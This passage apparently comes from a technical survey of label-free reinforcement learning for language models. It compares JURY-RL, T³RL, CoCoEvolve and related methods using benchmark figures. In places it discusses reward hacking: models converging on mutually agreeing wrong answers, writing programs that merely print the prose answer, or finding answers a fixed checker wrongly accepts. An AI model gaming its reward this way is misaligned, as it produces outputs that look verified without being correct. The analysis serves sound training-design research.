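| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.92 | 32.00 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
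| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 41.82 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL trains without true labels, yet its results almost exactly match those of training with them. The two methods tied overall for the 7B model, but JURY-RL averaged 46.9 on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.4 for training with true labels. A five-point lead on a general-knowledge test made up much of that gap. In a separate table of single-attempt results in the same paper, JURY-RL is ahead in mathematics by 48.1 to 46.6, so it is hard to say which method is better in that subject.

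The 72B column shows a distillation baseline, in which a 72B model answers each problem once and training uses its answer as the label. For the two smaller models, this did about as well as the Lean pipeline, so much of their improvement over voting could come simply from involving a larger model. For the 7B model, JURY-RL was 2.1 points better, which suggests that the proofs contribute something that a larger model's answers do not. A fairer test would use one of the pipeline's 32B models as the teacher. The checker, QwQ-32B, is a reasoning model and may well be a better teacher than the older 72B model.

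Chen and colleagues tested the fallback's contribution by replacing it with three alternatives. With zero reward for unproved majorities, the averages were 33.5, 30.6 and 43.2, in the order of the table. Random rewards did much worse. Rewarding the unproved majority led to collapse. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.0 on AIME 2024, and all three models scored 0.0 on AIME 2025. The 7B model's AMC score fell from 22.4 before training to 14.8. However, its accuracy on the easy GSM8K problems rose from 71.0 to 90.5 percent, so anyone who monitored only GSM8K would have missed the collapse.

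This result is odd, because the variant rewards the majority whether or not there is a proof, which makes it identical to plain majority voting as the paper defines the two rewards. Yet the 7B model scored 11.3 percent on AIME 2024 with plain voting and 0 percent with the variant. Either the variant differs in some detail that the paper leaves out, or two runs with the same reward can end very differently. The second possibility would fit what the advantages imply about runaway majorities, and it would also mean that differences of a fraction of a point in the table are not worth interpreting.

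A training step takes about 100 seconds with true labels, and the Lean proofs add about 200 seconds when all the answers are new. The system stores each result, so the added time shrinks as the model starts to repeat its answers.

### The closest test of a direct agreement reward

T³RL and JURY-RL both use a formal check to decide which majority answer to reward. Neither rewards a model for agreement between its own prose and program. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that directly rewards agreement between a prose solution and a program when the model has derived each from the question alone, though one may exist.

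The nearest thing is CoCoEvolve, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Driven Co-Evolution for Self-Supervised Cross-Representation Learning*, apply to charts. One model looks at an image of a chart and writes out its data as a table, a description of its design, and code that draws it. A second model gets only the table and the description, and writes its own drawing code. A program then runs both pieces of code. The reward has four parts:

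- whether the output has the required format
- how similar the two pieces of code are, and whether both run
- how similar the two redrawn charts are to each other
- how similar each redrawn chart is to the original image

Training updates both models. If they were scored only on the comparisons between them, both could produce the same blank chart and do well. Guo and colleagues include the comparison with the original to prevent this.

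The failures they examined before training resemble those found on word problems. When the model misread a chart, the same mistake tended to appear in every format. In the printed example, both the table and the code give 8,000 as the highest price of a BMW, but the chart shows 10,000. The formats also differed. The model left the right half of the figure out of the table, but attempted to draw it in the code with inaccurate data.

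Training mostly taught the models to write code that runs. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of successful runs rose from 78.5 to 92.6 percent, while the quality of the code, as judged by another model, rose only from 41.0 to 42.8 percent. Using the same reward to select the best of several attempts by the original model raised quality to 51.8 percent, and combining training and selection raised it to 53.4 percent. As with T³RL on AIME, most of the gain from the agreement signal came from selection.

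Two differences limit how far this applies to word problems. The second model translates the first one's table, so it will copy a misread price. More importantly, software can run drawing code and compare the picture with the original chart, which will reveal a wrong bar. Running Maria's program can't reproduce the sentence about her raise. A model could write a question to fit the program, but the check would then rely on another model's reading, where CoCoEvolve relies on the original chart.

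### What stays fixed during training

These methods differ most in which parts of the check can change while the model learns.

| Design | Who writes the second format | Does training change the writer? | What else stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement reward | The model in training | Yes | The interpreter |
| T³RL | A separate small coding model | No | The interpreter or Z3 |
| JURY-RL | Three 32B models | No | Lean |
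| CoCoEvolve | A second model | Yes | The drawing software and the original chart |

In the calculation with Maria's two answers, fixing the second format can change which answer training reaches. If the prose starts at 40 percent correct and the programs at 55 percent, training both leads to the wrong answer, $126,000. If the programs stay fixed at 55 percent, the slope for the prose is always 2 × 0.55 − 1, which is positive, so the prose moves steadily to the right answer, $132,000. This helps only if the fixed side is right more than half the time. With the prose at 70 percent and the programs fixed at 45 percent, training pulls the prose down to the wrong answer, whereas training both would have led to the right one.

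A fixed second format therefore keeps the model from drifting toward answers that agree only with each other, but it also makes the fixed side's usual reading of a question final. It also prevents the model from learning to write programs that simply print the prose answer. The model can still find answers that the fixed checker wrongly accepts, so the checker's precision needs to be measured again as training continues. The figures for JURY-RL's 7B model make this possible.

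One reason to train the checker is that a fixed one can fall behind a model that keeps improving. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) train one model both to write solutions and to judge them, all in prose. On questions where a large majority agrees, they use the majority answer to train the judge. On questions with weak majorities, the judge picks the pseudo-label. In between, they use the plain majority, because judging brought almost no improvement there. Across six benchmarks, accuracy was on average 9.8 points higher than with TTRL. However, if the model confidently misreads raises like Maria's, the judge will be trained on those wrong answers and will carry the misreading over to the uncertain questions.

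The main experiments on T³RL and JURY-RL used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In an additional test on a 14-billion-parameter model, JURY-RL averaged 49.8 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.2 percent for majority voting. All of these models are far smaller than current leading models, and the difference affects more than the size of the gains. Small models make many slips that code and proofs are good at catching, and JURY-RL could pair its 7B model with larger fixed models that read the questions better. A laboratory training its strongest model has no fixed model that reads the questions better.
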